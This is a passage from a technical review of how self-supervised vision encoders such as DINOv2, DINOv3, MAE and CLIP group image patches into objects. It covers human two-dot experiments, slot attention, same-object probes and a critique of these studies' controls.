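The method outputs one object per image. The second assumption fails when the dog fills most of the frame, because the patches with the fewest links may then belong to the background. If two similar dogs touch, patches on both will probably correlate with the seed, and the box may enclose the pair. TokenCut, a method from 2022, replaces the seed with a normalised cut of the whole graph, but one cut yields only two groups. Separating a dog, a car and a lawn takes at least two cuts, and someone has to decide when to stop. *Human-like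 Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (Adeli, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) reports that both methods succeed when an image has one salient object.

A better encoder does not always give LOST a better graph. DINOv2's similarity maps contain artefacts, and *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) cleaned up the maps and improved LOST's results by adding an extra token to the already trained network. A low score from a graph method may therefore be due to a few odd patches rather than a lack of grouping.

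### The same dots for people and models

Adeli and colleagues tested whether encoders group patches the way people group parts of a scene. They asked participants whether two dots on a photograph lay on the same object. One dot was always at the centre of the image, on an object that overlapped a second object. The other was about 3 or 6 degrees of visual angle away, on either the same object or a different one. Each of 255 photographs was used in all four combinations of distance and object, for a total of 1,020 trials. The same-object and different-object versions had matched distances, so participants couldn't rely on the distance between the dots to answer.

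Each of the 72 students saw only one version of a given photograph and had to keep their eyes on the central dot. They answered correctly 90% of the time. They were faster when both dots were on the same object, and faster still when those dots were close together. When the dots were on different objects, the distance between them had little effect on the average time. Students also took longer when the dots lay on parts with different textures, near an outline or on a narrow part of the object, or when the scene contained several objects of the same kind.

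To test the models, the researchers trained a small two-layer network, the readout, to classify the last-layer vectors of the two patches under the dots as "same" or "different". They trained it on about 30,000 other trials, which they generated from COCO, a collection of photographs in which people have outlined the objects. They trained a second readout to predict reaction times and tested it on trials not used in its training. ConvNeXt, which appears in the results below, is a convolutional network, which passes small filters over the image and has no attention.

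| Encoder | Training | Same or different, % correct | Reaction times, share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 ViT | images alone | 91.9 | 0.83 |
| DINOv2 ViT | images alone | 89.0 | 0.77 |
| DINOv3 ConvNeXt | imitating a DINOv3 ViT | 86.7 | 0.76 |
| MAE ViT | images alone | 80.7 | 0.74 |
| DINO ViT | images alone | 76.5 | 0.71 |
| ViT, ImageNet-21k | class labels | 72.2 | 0.59 |
| ViT, ImageNet-1k | class labels | 70.6 | 0.59 |
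| ConvNeXt, ImageNet-21k | class labels | 67.4 | 0.56 |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet-1k | class labels | 60.0 | 0.47 |

The average times of one half of the participants correlated at 0.42 with those of the other half, and this is the ceiling. DINOv3's raw correlation was 0.35, which is fairly close to the ceiling, but the data are noisy, with only about 18 people per trial.

The large gap between DINOv3 and the label-trained ViTs can't all be due to the absence of labels, because DINOv2 and DINOv3 also trained on far more images than the ImageNet-1k network. It is fairer to compare the ViTs trained only on ImageNet-1k, where DINO beat the label-trained network by 6 points and MAE beat it by 10. DINO and MAE's ranking is less certain, because other studies of MAE conflict with this one. Training with labels on ImageNet-21k, which has more images and more labels, improved the score by less than two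 points.

These accuracies depend on a trained readout, which may have learned something about objects from its 30,000 examples. The researchers therefore also scored the affinity maps directly, with the ROC method above. They took the map of the patch under the central dot, counted patches inside and outside the human outline as they lowered the threshold, and averaged the curves over all trials. DINOv3 again came first and DINOv2 second. Within DINOv3, the score tended to rise with depth, and the 12 heads of the last layer did about equally well. Across the nine encoders, this score had a rank correlation of 0.95 with how well each encoder predicted reaction times. Nine encoders from a few families are a small sample, but the correlation hardly changed (0.92) when a simpler, linear readout predicted the times.

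A high AUC is good evidence that an encoder groups an object's patches together (unity), but little evidence that it separates similar objects (individuation). Suppose an image contains two dogs, each covering a tenth of it, and the map for a patch on one dog is equally bright on both and dark elsewhere. The other dog makes up only one-ninth of the area outside the outline, so the AUC is 8/9 + 1/2 × 1/9, or 0.94, even though the encoder has represented only that a patch shows a dog, not which one. If the calculation left out the background and counted only the second dog's patches as outside, the same map would score 0.5. Position can also inflate the score, because patches of one object lie near each other. Matching the distances doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to the two dots and not to the rest of the map.

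An earlier version of the project offers one explanation of why distance matters within an object. In *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans*, Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2023) simulated attention that starts at the central dot and spreads. At each step, the attended region grows to include adjoining patches whose average similarity to the region exceeds a threshold. Attention therefore reaches a nearby dot on the same object in fewer steps than a distant one. In the six-patch example, with a threshold of 0.45, the region would grow from the ear to the flank. The tail's average similarity to those two patches is 0.5 and the bumper's is 0.35, so only the tail would join next, assuming it adjoins them. The simulation predicted people's reaction times better with features from self-supervised ViTs than with features from convolutional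 networks.

### Changing the similarities between patches

The evidence so far is a correlation between two properties of finished encoders. DINOv3's training is a more direct test because it acts on the Gram matrix itself. *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025) explains that during long training runs, the patch vectors grow more similar to the class token and lose local detail. If the vectors for the ear, the tail and the door all move towards a description of the whole scene, they also become more similar to each other, and the affinity maps blur. Gram anchoring counters this by preserving the similarities from an earlier stage of training, when the patch vectors captured local detail better.

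Adeli and colleagues used the same idea to alter the label-trained encoders in the lower part of the table, two ViTs and two ConvNeXts. They continued training only the last block of each, with one loss that trained the encoder to predict the correct ImageNet classes and another that penalised differences between its Gram matrix and DINOv3's. Accuracy on the dot task rose by roughly 8 to 18 points, the affinity maps followed the outlines more closely, and all four networks predicted reaction times better. The reaction-time score rose from 0.59 to 0.72 for one ViT and to 0.70 for the other.

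The gain came from the pattern of similarities between patches, not just from contact with a better teacher. As a control, the researchers made the two ViTs imitate DINOv3's class token instead, and their reaction-time scores stayed at 0.59 and 0.58. ImageNet accuracy was the same as after equivalent training without the Gram loss, so an encoder can evidently classify photographs equally well with or without this grouping. That may be why training on labels doesn't produce much of it. The experiment doesn't explain how DINOv3 acquired its own grouping or show that any later network would use it.

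### Objects that the training objective rewards

Training may favor some objects in an image over others, although similarity maps treat them all alike. In *Interpreting the structure of multi-object representations in vision encoders*, Khajuria, Dias and colleagues (2024) studied nine encoders using photographs that contained one prominent object and one that usually matters less to the scene, such as a cat or dog with a bench, chair, couch or bed. They used six sets of these photographs, 16,288 images in total, balanced so that the presence of a dog gave no clue to the furniture. They trained linear probes to identify each object's category from the class token, the average of the object's own patch vectors, or single patches.

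In BLIP, a captioning model, a probe identified the prominent object 91% of the time from the class token and 92% from the average of the object's own patches. For the less prominent object, the figures were 66% and 81%. These are lower partly because there were four possible answers instead of two, but that doesn't explain the gap between the class token and the patches. The less prominent object's patches still contained information about it, some of which was lost when the encoder summarised the image. Most of the other encoders showed the same pattern, but in the larger CLIP the class token did better than the objects' patches.

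They then sorted the images by whether BLIP's own caption mentioned the object. For less prominent objects that the caption mentioned, accuracy was 96% from the class token and 99% from the object's patches. For those it left out, accuracy was 79% and 82%. In a larger captioning model, accuracy on the less prominent object fell from 87% at layer 20 to 73% at layer 23, close to the output. Both results fit the idea that training on captions makes an encoder discard what captions often omit. But objects that captions leave out are also often small or half hidden, which could also lower accuracy, and nobody retrained an encoder on different captions to separate these causes.

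Khajuria and colleagues also measured how far information spreads between objects. Let $A_{sp}$ be the accuracy with which the less prominent object's patches identify the prominent one, and $A_{pp}$ the accuracy with which the prominent object's own patches do so. Their measure of entanglement is

$$M_2 = \frac{A_{sp}}{A_{pp}}$$

In BLIP's last layer, accuracy at telling whether the animal is a cat or a dog is 0.85 from the chair's patches and 0.92 from the animal's own, an entanglement ratio of about 0.92. The ratio can't fall much below 0.5, because guessing between two options is right half the time. Across the nine encoders, those with more entanglement tended to have a larger drop in accuracy for objects that captions didn't mention (a correlation of 0.74).

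An encoder can show entanglement without confusing the two objects. The patches on a chair might contain the information that a dog is nearby, clearly marked as context, and the probe would still succeed. These probes also test only for categories, not particular objects.

### Models with grouping built in

Object-centric learning research builds networks with dedicated components for representing objects. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known design, slot attention, which converts a set of image features into a chosen number $K$ of vectors called slots. The paper compares these slots to object files.

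The slots start as random vectors from one common distribution, so none is reserved for a particular kind or place. Each round of slot attention then has three steps. First, every image feature $x_i$ gets a score for every slot $s_k$, and a softmax turns the scores into weights:

$$A_{ik} = \frac{e^{M_{ik}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{M_{il}}}, \qquad M_{ik} = \frac{k(x_i)\cdot q(s_k)}{\sqrt{D}}$$

Here $k$ and $q$ are learned matrices and $D$ is the length of the vectors they produce. In ordinary attention, the weights for each query add up to 1 across the features. In slot attention, the weights for each feature add up to 1 across the slots, so the slots compete for it. If a patch on the dog has scores of 2, 0 and 0 for three slots, about 79% of its weight goes to the first slot and the other two share the rest.

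Next, each slot takes the weighted average of the features it has won,

$$u_k = \sum_i \frac{A_{ik}}{\sum_j A_{jk}}\, v(x_i)$$

where $v$ is another learned matrix. Finally, a small recurrent network combines this average with the slot's previous vector. After three rounds, each slot has usually settled on one region. The procedure resembles k-means clustering, which alternates between assigning points to cluster centres and moving the centres, except that training shapes what counts as similar.

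The model learns by reconstructing its input image. A decoder turns each slot separately into a picture and a mask, the masks blend the pictures into one image, and the loss is the squared error against the original pixels. On rendered scenes of up to six simple solids, the masks scored 98.8 on the adjusted Rand index, which measures how well two groupings agree (0 for chance, 100 for a perfect match, with the background left out). A greyscale version scored 98.5, so the method didn't need colour to separate the solids. With more slots, it also worked well on scenes with more objects than those in training.

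Giving a model slots doesn't guarantee that each slot will represent an object, however. On a simple dataset of coloured blocks, one of five training runs divided the images into stripes. Locatello and colleagues left that run out of the average, noting that such failures are easy to spot from their high reconstruction error. They also expected difficulty with complicated backgrounds and textures. In a photograph of a dog on grass, the grass may account for far more of the pixel error than the dog, so a slot can reduce the loss more by encoding the grass.

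Researchers overcame this mostly by using the encoders discussed above. According to *FORLA* (2025), recent slot models for real images all rely on large pretrained encoders and reconstruct the encoders' feature maps instead of pixels. Dinosaur, for example, is trained to reconstruct DINO's patch features. DINO already gives similar vectors to patches of one object, so Dinosaur's training target contains part of the grouping. Choosing the number of slots is still a problem, because too many can split a dog into parts and too few can merge it with a car. *MetaSlot* (2025) aims to remove the fixed number, and *When Slots Compete* (2026) merges slots during training.

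In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) question whether slots are worth this effort. They compared three slot models with two segmentation models, HQES and SAM, which divide an image into masks without naming anything. They tested the models on synthetic scenes of up to 23 scanned objects and scored them by mean best overlap, which is the overlap between each true object and the predicted mask that fits it best, averaged over objects. On the more crowded scenes, the best slot model scored 29.9, HQES 63.8 and SAM 69.7, though neither segmentation model had trained on such scenes.

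Rubinstein and colleagues then used the masks for classification, in a method called OCCAM. For each mask, OCCAM greys out everything except the masked object, crops the image and gives the result to an ordinary encoder. On bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, this raised CLIP's accuracy on the hardest group from 83.6% to 96.0%, but OCCAM used the correct label to choose which mask to classify. When it used the classifier's confidence instead, accuracy was 86.8%, and on another benchmark choosing by confidence did worse than plain CLIP (88.6% against 91.9%). Rubinstein and colleagues present the label-aided version as a test of the masks, and accept that picking out the relevant object is still unsolved.

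Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that object-centric learning has largely reached its original goal of isolating objects. That is reasonable if the goal is to obtain masks, but HQES and SAM learned from example masks that specified where one object ends and the next begins. Even without category names, this training data reflects human decisions about what counts as an object. They see no reason to avoid such help, and point out that infants also have motion and depth cues. *Beyond the Encoder* (2026) looks for object representations that form inside segmentation models before they output a mask. OCCAM's encoder receives one object at a time, so its results don't show whether an encoder can represent two dogs separately when both are in view.

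## Training a same-object probe and checking what it reads

Cosine similarity gives every number in a patch's vector equal weight. If only a small part of the vector marks which object the patch belongs to, and the rest describes colour, texture and position, the similarity will mostly reflect the rest. A trained probe can learn which part matters. Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether two patches lie on the same object from the patches' vectors, and their best probe classified 90.2% of pairs correctly. But patches on one object also tend to lie close together and to share a category, so a probe could score well without any information about particular objects.

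### Why a product can detect sameness and a sum can't

Let $x$ and $y$ be the vectors of two patches and $\sigma$ the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Li and colleagues compared four kinds of probe:

| Probe | Probability that the patches share an object |
|---|---|
| Linear | $\sigma(w\cdot x + w\cdot y + b)$ |
| Diagonal | $\sigma\big(\sum_k w_k x_k y_k + b\big)$ |
| Quadratic | $\sigma(x^\top W y + b)$, with $W$ symmetric |
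| Pointwise | $\sum_c p(c)\,q(c)$, with $p=\text{softmax}(W_c x+b_c)$ and $q=\text{softmax}(W_c y+b_c)$ |

The linear probe adds up evidence from each patch separately, which can't work for sameness. Suppose one number in each vector is +1 on the dog and −1 on the car:

| Pair | $x$ | $y$ | $x+y$ | $xy$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog, dog | +1 | +1 | 2 | 1 |
| car, car | −1 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| dog, car | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

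To answer "same" for the first two pairs, the linear probe needs both $2w+b$ and $-2w+b$ to be positive. Adding the two gives $2b>0$, so $b$ must be positive. But the sum for the dog and the car is 0, so the probe's output is $b$ and it wrongly answers "same" for any $w$ and $b$ that get the first two pairs right. If the probe is given the product instead of the sum, $w=1$ and $b=0$ give the right answer for each pair.

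Three objects need at least two such numbers. If the dog has the code (+1, +1), the car (+1, −1) and a lamp post (−1, +1), the products add up to 2 for two patches on one object and to 0 or −2 otherwise, so a bias of −1 separates them. The diagonal probe computes this kind of sum, with a learned weight for each number. The quadratic probe can also multiply different numbers by each other, which lets it find a code that lies along any direction in the vector. Its score is equivalent to

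$$x^\top W y = \sum_k s_k\,(a_k\cdot x)(a_k\cdot y), \qquad s_k=\pm 1$$

where each $a_k$ is a learned direction. Agreement between two patches along a direction raises the score if $s_k$ is +1 and lowers it if $s_k$ is −1.

The pointwise probe classifies each patch separately, then compares the results. One version sorts patches into categories, so it would count patches on two different dogs as the same object. Another assigns each patch to one of ten numbered objects in the image.

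Li and colleagues trained the probes on ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which people have outlined and named the objects. They divided each image into a 37 by 37 grid of patches, drew 64 patches at random in each round, and trained on every pair of them. From the middle layers of DINOv2-Large onwards, the quadratic probe did best. The diagonal probe beat the linear probe even though both have the same number of weights, so the advantage of multiplying doesn't come from having a larger probe. The quadratic probe has about a million weights and the diagonal probe has 1,024, which may explain some of the quadratic probe's lead.

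Li and colleagues also take the quadratic probe's lead over the category version as evidence that the encoder represents which of two identical cars a patch belongs to. That doesn't follow, because a quadratic probe can combine category with position. If $u$ and $v$ are the horizontal positions of the patches, then

$$(u-v)^2 = u^2 - 2uv + v^2$$

and every term is a product of something about one patch and something about the other (counting the constant 1). If the vectors contain each patch's position and its square, the probe can compute distance. It could then answer "same" for patches that share a category and lie close together. This would beat the category probe even if the encoder had no state for either car.

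### What 90.2% is worth

Only 27.4% of the pairs in this test lie on the same object, so a probe that always predicts "different" is right 72.6% of the time. The share of that probe's errors that a trained probe removes, (accuracy − 72.6) / 27.4, is therefore more informative than accuracy alone. The accuracies below are for each encoder's best layer, and a depth of 1 is the last layer.

| Encoder | Accuracy, % | Share of errors removed, % | Depth of best layer |
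|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | 86.7 | 51 | 1.00 |
| DINOv2-Base | 87.5 | 54 | 0.82 |
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2 | 64 | 0.78 |
| DINOv2-Giant | 88.8 | 59 | 0.77 |
| ViT-Large, class labels | 84.2 | 42 | 0.39 |
| CLIP ViT-Large | 82.9 | 38 | 0.65 |
| MAE ViT-Large | 76.3 | 14 | 0.13 |

Probes on DINOv2-Large and CLIP are only about 7 points apart in accuracy, but the DINOv2-Large probe removes 64% of the errors and the CLIP probe removes 38%. Li and colleagues conclude that encoders acquire object binding from certain training objectives, since the same architecture shows little binding after MAE training.

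Part of the gap may come from how they prepared the images. DINOv2 processed each picture whole. For CLIP, which takes smaller inputs, they enlarged the picture to match DINOv2's grid, cut it into squares of 224 pixels and ran the encoder on each square separately. Patches in different squares therefore can't exchange information through attention. If a dog's head falls in one square and its tail in the next, any similarity between their CLIP vectors has to come from what each square contains on its own.

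Distance alone also does fairly well on this test. A single threshold on the distance between two patches gives 77.2%, which is slightly better than the MAE probe. (The paper's wording leaves open whether this is distance in the image or between vectors, but it presents the baseline as a property of the dataset, which suggests the image.)

Category matters more than distance. *Objects as Addresses* (2026) reconstructed the ADE20K test and found that only 1.0% of its pairs came from two objects of the same category. A probe that treated all such pairs, such as patches from two different dogs, as one object would therefore lose only about one point of accuracy. In the same study, on pairs drawn the same way from Pascal VOC, another collection of outlined photographs, predicting from only whether two patches shared a category gave an AUC of 0.948. The 90.2% is therefore good evidence for unity,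 meaning that DINOv2's vectors link patches on one object and separate them from the surroundings, but it hardly tests individuation.

Li and colleagues' probe also did better than cosine similarity, but that comparison was probably too easy. They trained only a bias for the similarity score, without a scale. Because cosine similarity can't exceed 1 and most pairs come from different objects, the fitted bias would make the baseline classify nearly every pair as "different", however informative the similarities were. The printed formula also has a minus sign that would make similar patches less likely to count as one object.

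### Identical red cars

Li and colleagues tested individuation more directly by composing an image with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. They applied the quadratic probe at each layer of DINOv2-Large. In early layers, a patch on one car scored high with anything red or similarly shaped. By the middle layers, it scored high mainly with other patches on its own car. In later layers, it began to score high with the other cars too, until the probe grouped all the cars as one object.

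They measured the shift on a simpler image with two identical cars and a boat. Before layer 12 of 24, pairs with one patch on each car correctly scored close to 0. Their scores then rose, and many were close to 1 by the last layer. Scores for pairs within one car also moved towards 1 over the same layers. The encoder seems to link the parts of a car more strongly as it loses the distinction between the two cars.

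They propose that the network uses position to tell similar-looking objects apart, then discards it when it is no longer needed. When they trained linear probes to predict each patch's coordinates, the error rose markedly at layer 21. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since both changes could result from later layers describing larger regions of the image.

If the shift from instances to categories is general, a researcher who picks the layer with the highest score may pick one that is past its best at telling instances apart. The ADE20K score peaks at layer 18, where the two cars have already begun to merge. Such merging barely lowers the score because the test has so few pairs of different objects from the same category.

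A second experiment used four identical cars, cut into patches in the same way. Li and colleagues subtracted the vector for each patch on car A from the vectors for the matching patches on cars B, C and D. The differences formed three separate clusters, which they interpret as a compact code for each object. But a roughly linear code for position would give the same result. Every patch on car B lies at the same offset from its match on car A, so the B–A differences would all be alike and would differ from the C–A ones. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a code for "car B" from a code for "a certain distance to the right of car A", which is the feature-placing alternative again.

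Other results suggest that the late merging is less complete than the probe indicates. *Objects as Addresses* pasted two copies of a zebra onto a photograph, using three zebras and three backgrounds, and examined which patches each copy's patches attended to. In smaller versions of DINOv2 and DINOv3, an attention head at layer 10 of 12 distinguished the copies in all nine combinations. The head computes attention from the vectors that enter its layer, so those vectors must still have contained the distinction. The probe may therefore stop distinguishing the two cars before the encoder does, because its training pairs encouraged it to use category much more than whatever separates lookalikes.

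Tartaglini and Lepori (2026), in *I Walk the Line*, trained the same kind of quadratic probe on images of two identical blobs to decide whether two patches came from the same blob. They then tested it on images where they had rotated the patches or shuffled them within each blob, so that the outline no longer formed a continuous curve. Across a range of encoders, the probes usually did better on intact blobs, so the vectors reflect the continuity of an outline. Accuracy on the scrambled blobs was still far above the 50.1% baseline. Since the blobs looked alike, much of that accuracy probably came from the patches' positions.

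### Shuffling and injecting the probe's component

To test whether the network uses what the probe detects, Li and colleagues altered the vectors at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large. They treated each vector as the sum of a feature part and a binding part, and used the matrix $W$ from the trained probe to extract the binding part. In one experiment, they shuffled the binding parts among the patches of an image. In the other, called injection, they moved each patch's binding part towards the average for its object, using the human-drawn outlines to decide which patches to average.

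They then trained new linear classifiers to divide the image by category or by individual object, and scored them by their mean percentage overlap with the true regions. They also computed DINO's training loss after shuffling, where lower is better.

| Change to the binding parts | Regions by category | Regions by object | DINO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 44.1 | 35.1 | 0.618 |
| half shuffled | 41.0 | 31.4 | 0.659 |
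| all shuffled | 39.2 | 28.2 | 0.675 |
| moved halfway to the object's average | 44.9 | 36.4 | – |
| replaced by the object's average | 43.6 | 37.0 | – |

Shuffling lowered the score for individual objects by about a fifth and the score for categories by about a ninth, as we would expect if the binding parts mattered more for objects than for categories. Injection raised the object score by 2 points, although full injection slightly lowered the category score.

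Li and colleagues don't report an important control for the shuffling experiment, which is to shuffle an equally large random part of the vectors. The directions in $W$ include anything that helped the probe, and the experiment doesn't test whether shuffling them leaves other properties alone, as Harding's condition requires. For instance, moving category information from a dog patch to a car patch would spoil a segmentation whether or not the network represents objects. A fair control would also need to change the vectors by the same amount, because random directions may contain little variation, and shuffling them would then do little harm.

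Injection has a similar weakness. Averaging any part of the vectors within a true outline adds information about that outline, so even a random part would probably produce some gain. Because the classifiers were new each time, their scores indicate how much information about the regions remained, not whether the original network depended on it. The DINO loss is better evidence on that point, but it also needs the random control. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established a causal link between object binding and performance on later tasks, and that a clean split into feature and binding parts is an assumption.

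Later studies include controls of this kind. Tartaglini and Lepori identified attention heads that respond to continuous outlines and replaced the outputs of the top five with their averages. This often reduced the probe's accuracy on intact blobs, relative to scrambled ones, more than doing the same to randomly chosen heads. *Objects as Addresses* edited one head so that a patch on one person attended to another person instead. Random edits of the same size barely changed the head's attention. These results don't fix the shuffling experiment, but they show that the control is practical.

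### How the score falls with distance

If an encoder represented a dog as one thing, a probe should link its nose to its tail about as readily as its nose to its eye. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, a single-author preprint, tested this on DINOv2-Large and DINOv3-Large. He trained probes on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs, and then measured how the probability of "same" depends on the distance $d$ between two patches of one object. The results fit

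$$P(\text{same}\mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c$$

Here $c$ is the value the probability approaches at long distances, $a$ is the curve's height above $c$ at distance zero, and $\lambda$ is the distance at which that height has shrunk to 37% of $a$. For DINOv3 on the COCO photographs, $\lambda$ was about 5.5 patches and $c$ about 0.43. The measured probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for those more than 15 patches apart.

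On ADE20K, the curves for objects of different sizes nearly coincided, so object size alone doesn't explain the decline. Accuracy on same-object pairs was 97.5% for objects of two to four patches and 61.6% for those of 64 or more, mainly because large objects contain more distant pairs. Two other kinds of probe also showed the decline, but its size depended on the probe. In DINOv3, the drop from near to far pairs ranged from 0.19 to 0.44, so neither $\lambda$ nor the height of the curve is a fixed property of the encoder.

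Singal accepts that some decline is expected, since nearby patches have similar vectors. He puts more weight on the floor, which he interprets as a link between distant patches that nearness can't explain. Testing this interpretation requires the probability for *different-object* pairs at the same distance, which he doesn't report. Suppose distant patches on one dog score 0.43. The probe distinguishes the two cases well if distant patches on a dog and a car score 0.10, but barely if they score 0.40. A probe that responded only to distance would give the same curve for both kinds of pair, and that curve could also have a floor. Because the training pairs were balanced, a probe with no information would output 0.5, so a floor of 0.43 isn't clearly above chance.

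*Objects as Addresses* compared two patches on one zebra with one patch on each of two zebras in the same photograph. It used equal numbers of each kind of pair at every offset, such as three columns right and one row down, so neither category nor distance could distinguish them. Without this matching, distance alone gave an AUC of 0.79 on COCO. With it, the cosine similarity of whole patch vectors reached only 0.55 to 0.63 across eight encoders, while the best comparisons within single attention heads reached 0.62 to 0.81. Most encoders contain the information, but whole-patch similarity detects little of it. Nobody has yet reported how a trained same-object probe performs on these pairs.

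### Lookalikes, parts and hidden objects

Singal also measured how much less often the probe correctly classified two objects as different when they shared a category. The rate was 13.5 points lower than for objects of different categories in DINOv2 and 12.5 points lower in DINOv3. The gap was still 12.6 points after he matched the pairs for distance and 13.1 after he matched them for object size. For cosine similarity with a well-chosen threshold, the gaps were 4.8 points in DINOv2 and 6.0 in DINOv3.

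So the trained probe mistakes lookalikes for the same object more than plain similarity does, relative to how each performs on other pairs. This suggests that training increased the probe's use of category. It doesn't mean that similarity is better at telling dogs apart, because a weaker classifier generally has less room for a gap, and one that guessed at random would have none. On COCO the gap was 10.5 points overall and 27.8 points for objects smaller than 24 patches, so the confusion was worst on small objects, where the probe otherwise does well.

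These results seem to conflict with the red-car results. The gap in DINOv2 was largest halfway through the network (13.5 points) and smallest at the last layer (4.0), whereas Li and colleagues found the cars most distinct in the middle and merged at the end. But Li and colleagues tested exact copies in a few composed images, while Singal tested many ordinary objects. The gap can also shrink because the probe gets worse on different categories. Singal measured only four layers per model and calls this part preliminary. The red cars show that instances can merge late in the network, but it is too early to treat this as a general rule about where instances turn into categories.

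The probe met the unity requirement for parts, linking a patch on a mug's handle to the rest of the mug as often as it linked two patches elsewhere on the mug. However, the training outlines included the handle as part of the mug, so the probe had learned to link them.

Before matching for object size, partly hidden objects scored 8 to 10 points higher than fully visible ones. After matching, they scored 0.3 points higher in DINOv3 and 1.3 points lower in DINOv2. Singal attributes the original difference to hidden objects in ADE20K being larger and more central. Size alone is a puzzling explanation, because accuracy fell as objects got larger elsewhere in the study. Still, the matched result gives no sign that covering part of an object weakens the link between its visible patches.

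### Control tasks

A probe's accuracy reflects both what the vectors contain and what the probe can learn on its own. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to estimate the second part. They worked on language, where a typical probe predicts whether a word is a noun or a verb. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random label that it keeps throughout, and a second probe of the same kind learns those labels. It can succeed only by memorising. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, gives the resulting measure as

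$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A probe with 90% accuracy on the real task and 85% on the control task has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about what the vectors encode. Hewitt and Liang found that linear and bilinear probes were more selective than small neural networks at similar accuracy when labelling parts of speech. The quadratic probe is bilinear, which is mildly reassuring, but a result about words doesn't show how much a probe with a million weights can memorise about pairs of patches.

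*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to control tasks that give each word one fixed random label. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but its control label never changes, so the control task may be trivial in a way that the real task isn't. This kind of control is also hard to apply to images, because patches rarely recur exactly and so there is no obvious counterpart to a word that keeps its label.

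For images, a better control would target a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used such a control with a language model, where the shortcut was position, because success was more common earlier in a chain of reasoning. The control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. A probe trained on the shuffled labels could still learn that early positions succeed more often, but nothing else about individual states.

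The same idea would work for patches, with distance in place of position. The researcher groups the pairs by distance, shuffles the "same" and "different" labels within each group, and trains a control probe on the shuffled labels. Suppose half of the pairs are near and half are far, and 80% of the near pairs and 10% of the far pairs lie on one object. A control probe that learned only this pattern would answer "same" for near pairs and "different" for far ones, and would be right 85% of the time. If the real probe were right 90% of the time, the 5-point difference would reflect information beyond distance. Shuffling labels within groups matched on both distance and category would control for both shortcuts.

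Neither Li and colleagues nor Singal reports a control task of this sort. The distance threshold, which scores 77.2%, is a rough substitute. The DINOv2-Large probe beats it by 13 points, which is too much for distance alone to explain. The CLIP probe beats it by about 6 points.

*Objects as Addresses* used two checks that don't require training a second probe on altered labels. It repeated its measurements with an untrained network, and with attention patterns taken from a different photograph. The scores were close to 0.5 in both cases, so the structure the paper found comes from training and from the objects in the picture. Running a same-object probe on an untrained encoder would show how much of the probe's accuracy comes from the patches' raw colours and positions.

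### Human outlines define the objects

No control task can correct for how the training labels divide a scene into objects. Every probe described here learned from outlines that people drew or shapes that researchers generated, so "same object" means "inside the same outline". A probe trained on separate outlines for a horse and its rider learns to separate them, but it would probably have learned to group them, from the same vectors, if annotators had drawn one outline around both. The probe's success shows that an encoder's vectors contain enough information to reproduce a human division of the scene, but not whether the encoder represents that division more strongly than others.

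It is hard to say how much freedom this gives the researcher. In the two-dot experiment, Adeli and colleagues removed images by hand when the intended object was unclear. Otherwise, people would presumably have matched the outlines on fewer than 90% of trials. The outlines in ADE20K and COCO also come with category names, so the measurement is not label-free. Training a probe on some categories and testing it on others would at least show whether it had learned something about objects in general.

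Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, build this dependence into their definitions. The researcher first lists the possible features and the possible objects, where each object is a combination of features. "Human" can be a feature in one such list and an object in another. Let $F$ record which features are present in a scene, $O$ which objects are present, and $Z$ the encoder's vectors. The information about binding beyond what the features themselves provide is

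$$I(O;Z\mid F) = I(O;Z) - I(F;Z)$$

Suppose the two displays from the binding problem, a red square with a green circle and a green square with a red circle, each appear half the time. Both contain all four features, so $F$ never varies and $I(F;Z)$ is 0. Identifying the display takes 1 bit of information. An encoder would score 0 if it only listed the features and 1 if it joined them correctly.

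Unlike this measure, which concerns features, the same-object probe concerns patches, so it can show that an encoder links all the patches of the red square without showing that the encoder represents the combination "red square" anywhere. Huang and colleagues found that the class token held less than half of the binding information in scenes with several objects, while the full set of patch vectors held nearly all of it. Their definition counts location as a feature, because otherwise two identical cars would be the same object. A high score therefore doesn't rule out feature-placing.

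### Why studies disagree about MAE

MAE comes out near the bottom in some studies and near the top in others. Li and colleagues put it well below a network trained on class labels, and Singal measured an AUC of 0.54 for it, close to chance. On Adeli and colleagues' dot task, MAE beat label-trained networks (80.7% against 70.6–72.2%). In *Objects as Addresses*, its best attention head scored 0.81 on matched pairs from Pascal VOC, the highest of eight encoders. The label-trained network scored 0.65, about the same as the original DINO.

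The studies differ in almost every choice that could matter:

| Study | MAE size | Layer | Readout | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Large | best of all layers | quadratic probe | random, mostly different objects |
| Singal | Large | one layer | quadratic probe | balanced |
| Adeli and colleagues | Base | last | two-layer network | balanced, matched for distance |
| *Objects as Addresses* | Base | best head | attention, no trained probe | one category, matched for distance and direction |

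The label-trained networks change rank between the two studies, but their results are similar when measured as the share of baseline errors removed. In the first study, the probe removed 42% of those errors. On the dots, where guessing is right half the time, the probes on the two label-trained ViTs removed 41% and 44%. The tests differ, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but these figures don't suggest that the studies conflict on label-trained networks. For MAE, the same calculation gives 14% in one study and 61% in the other, so most of the disagreement is about MAE.

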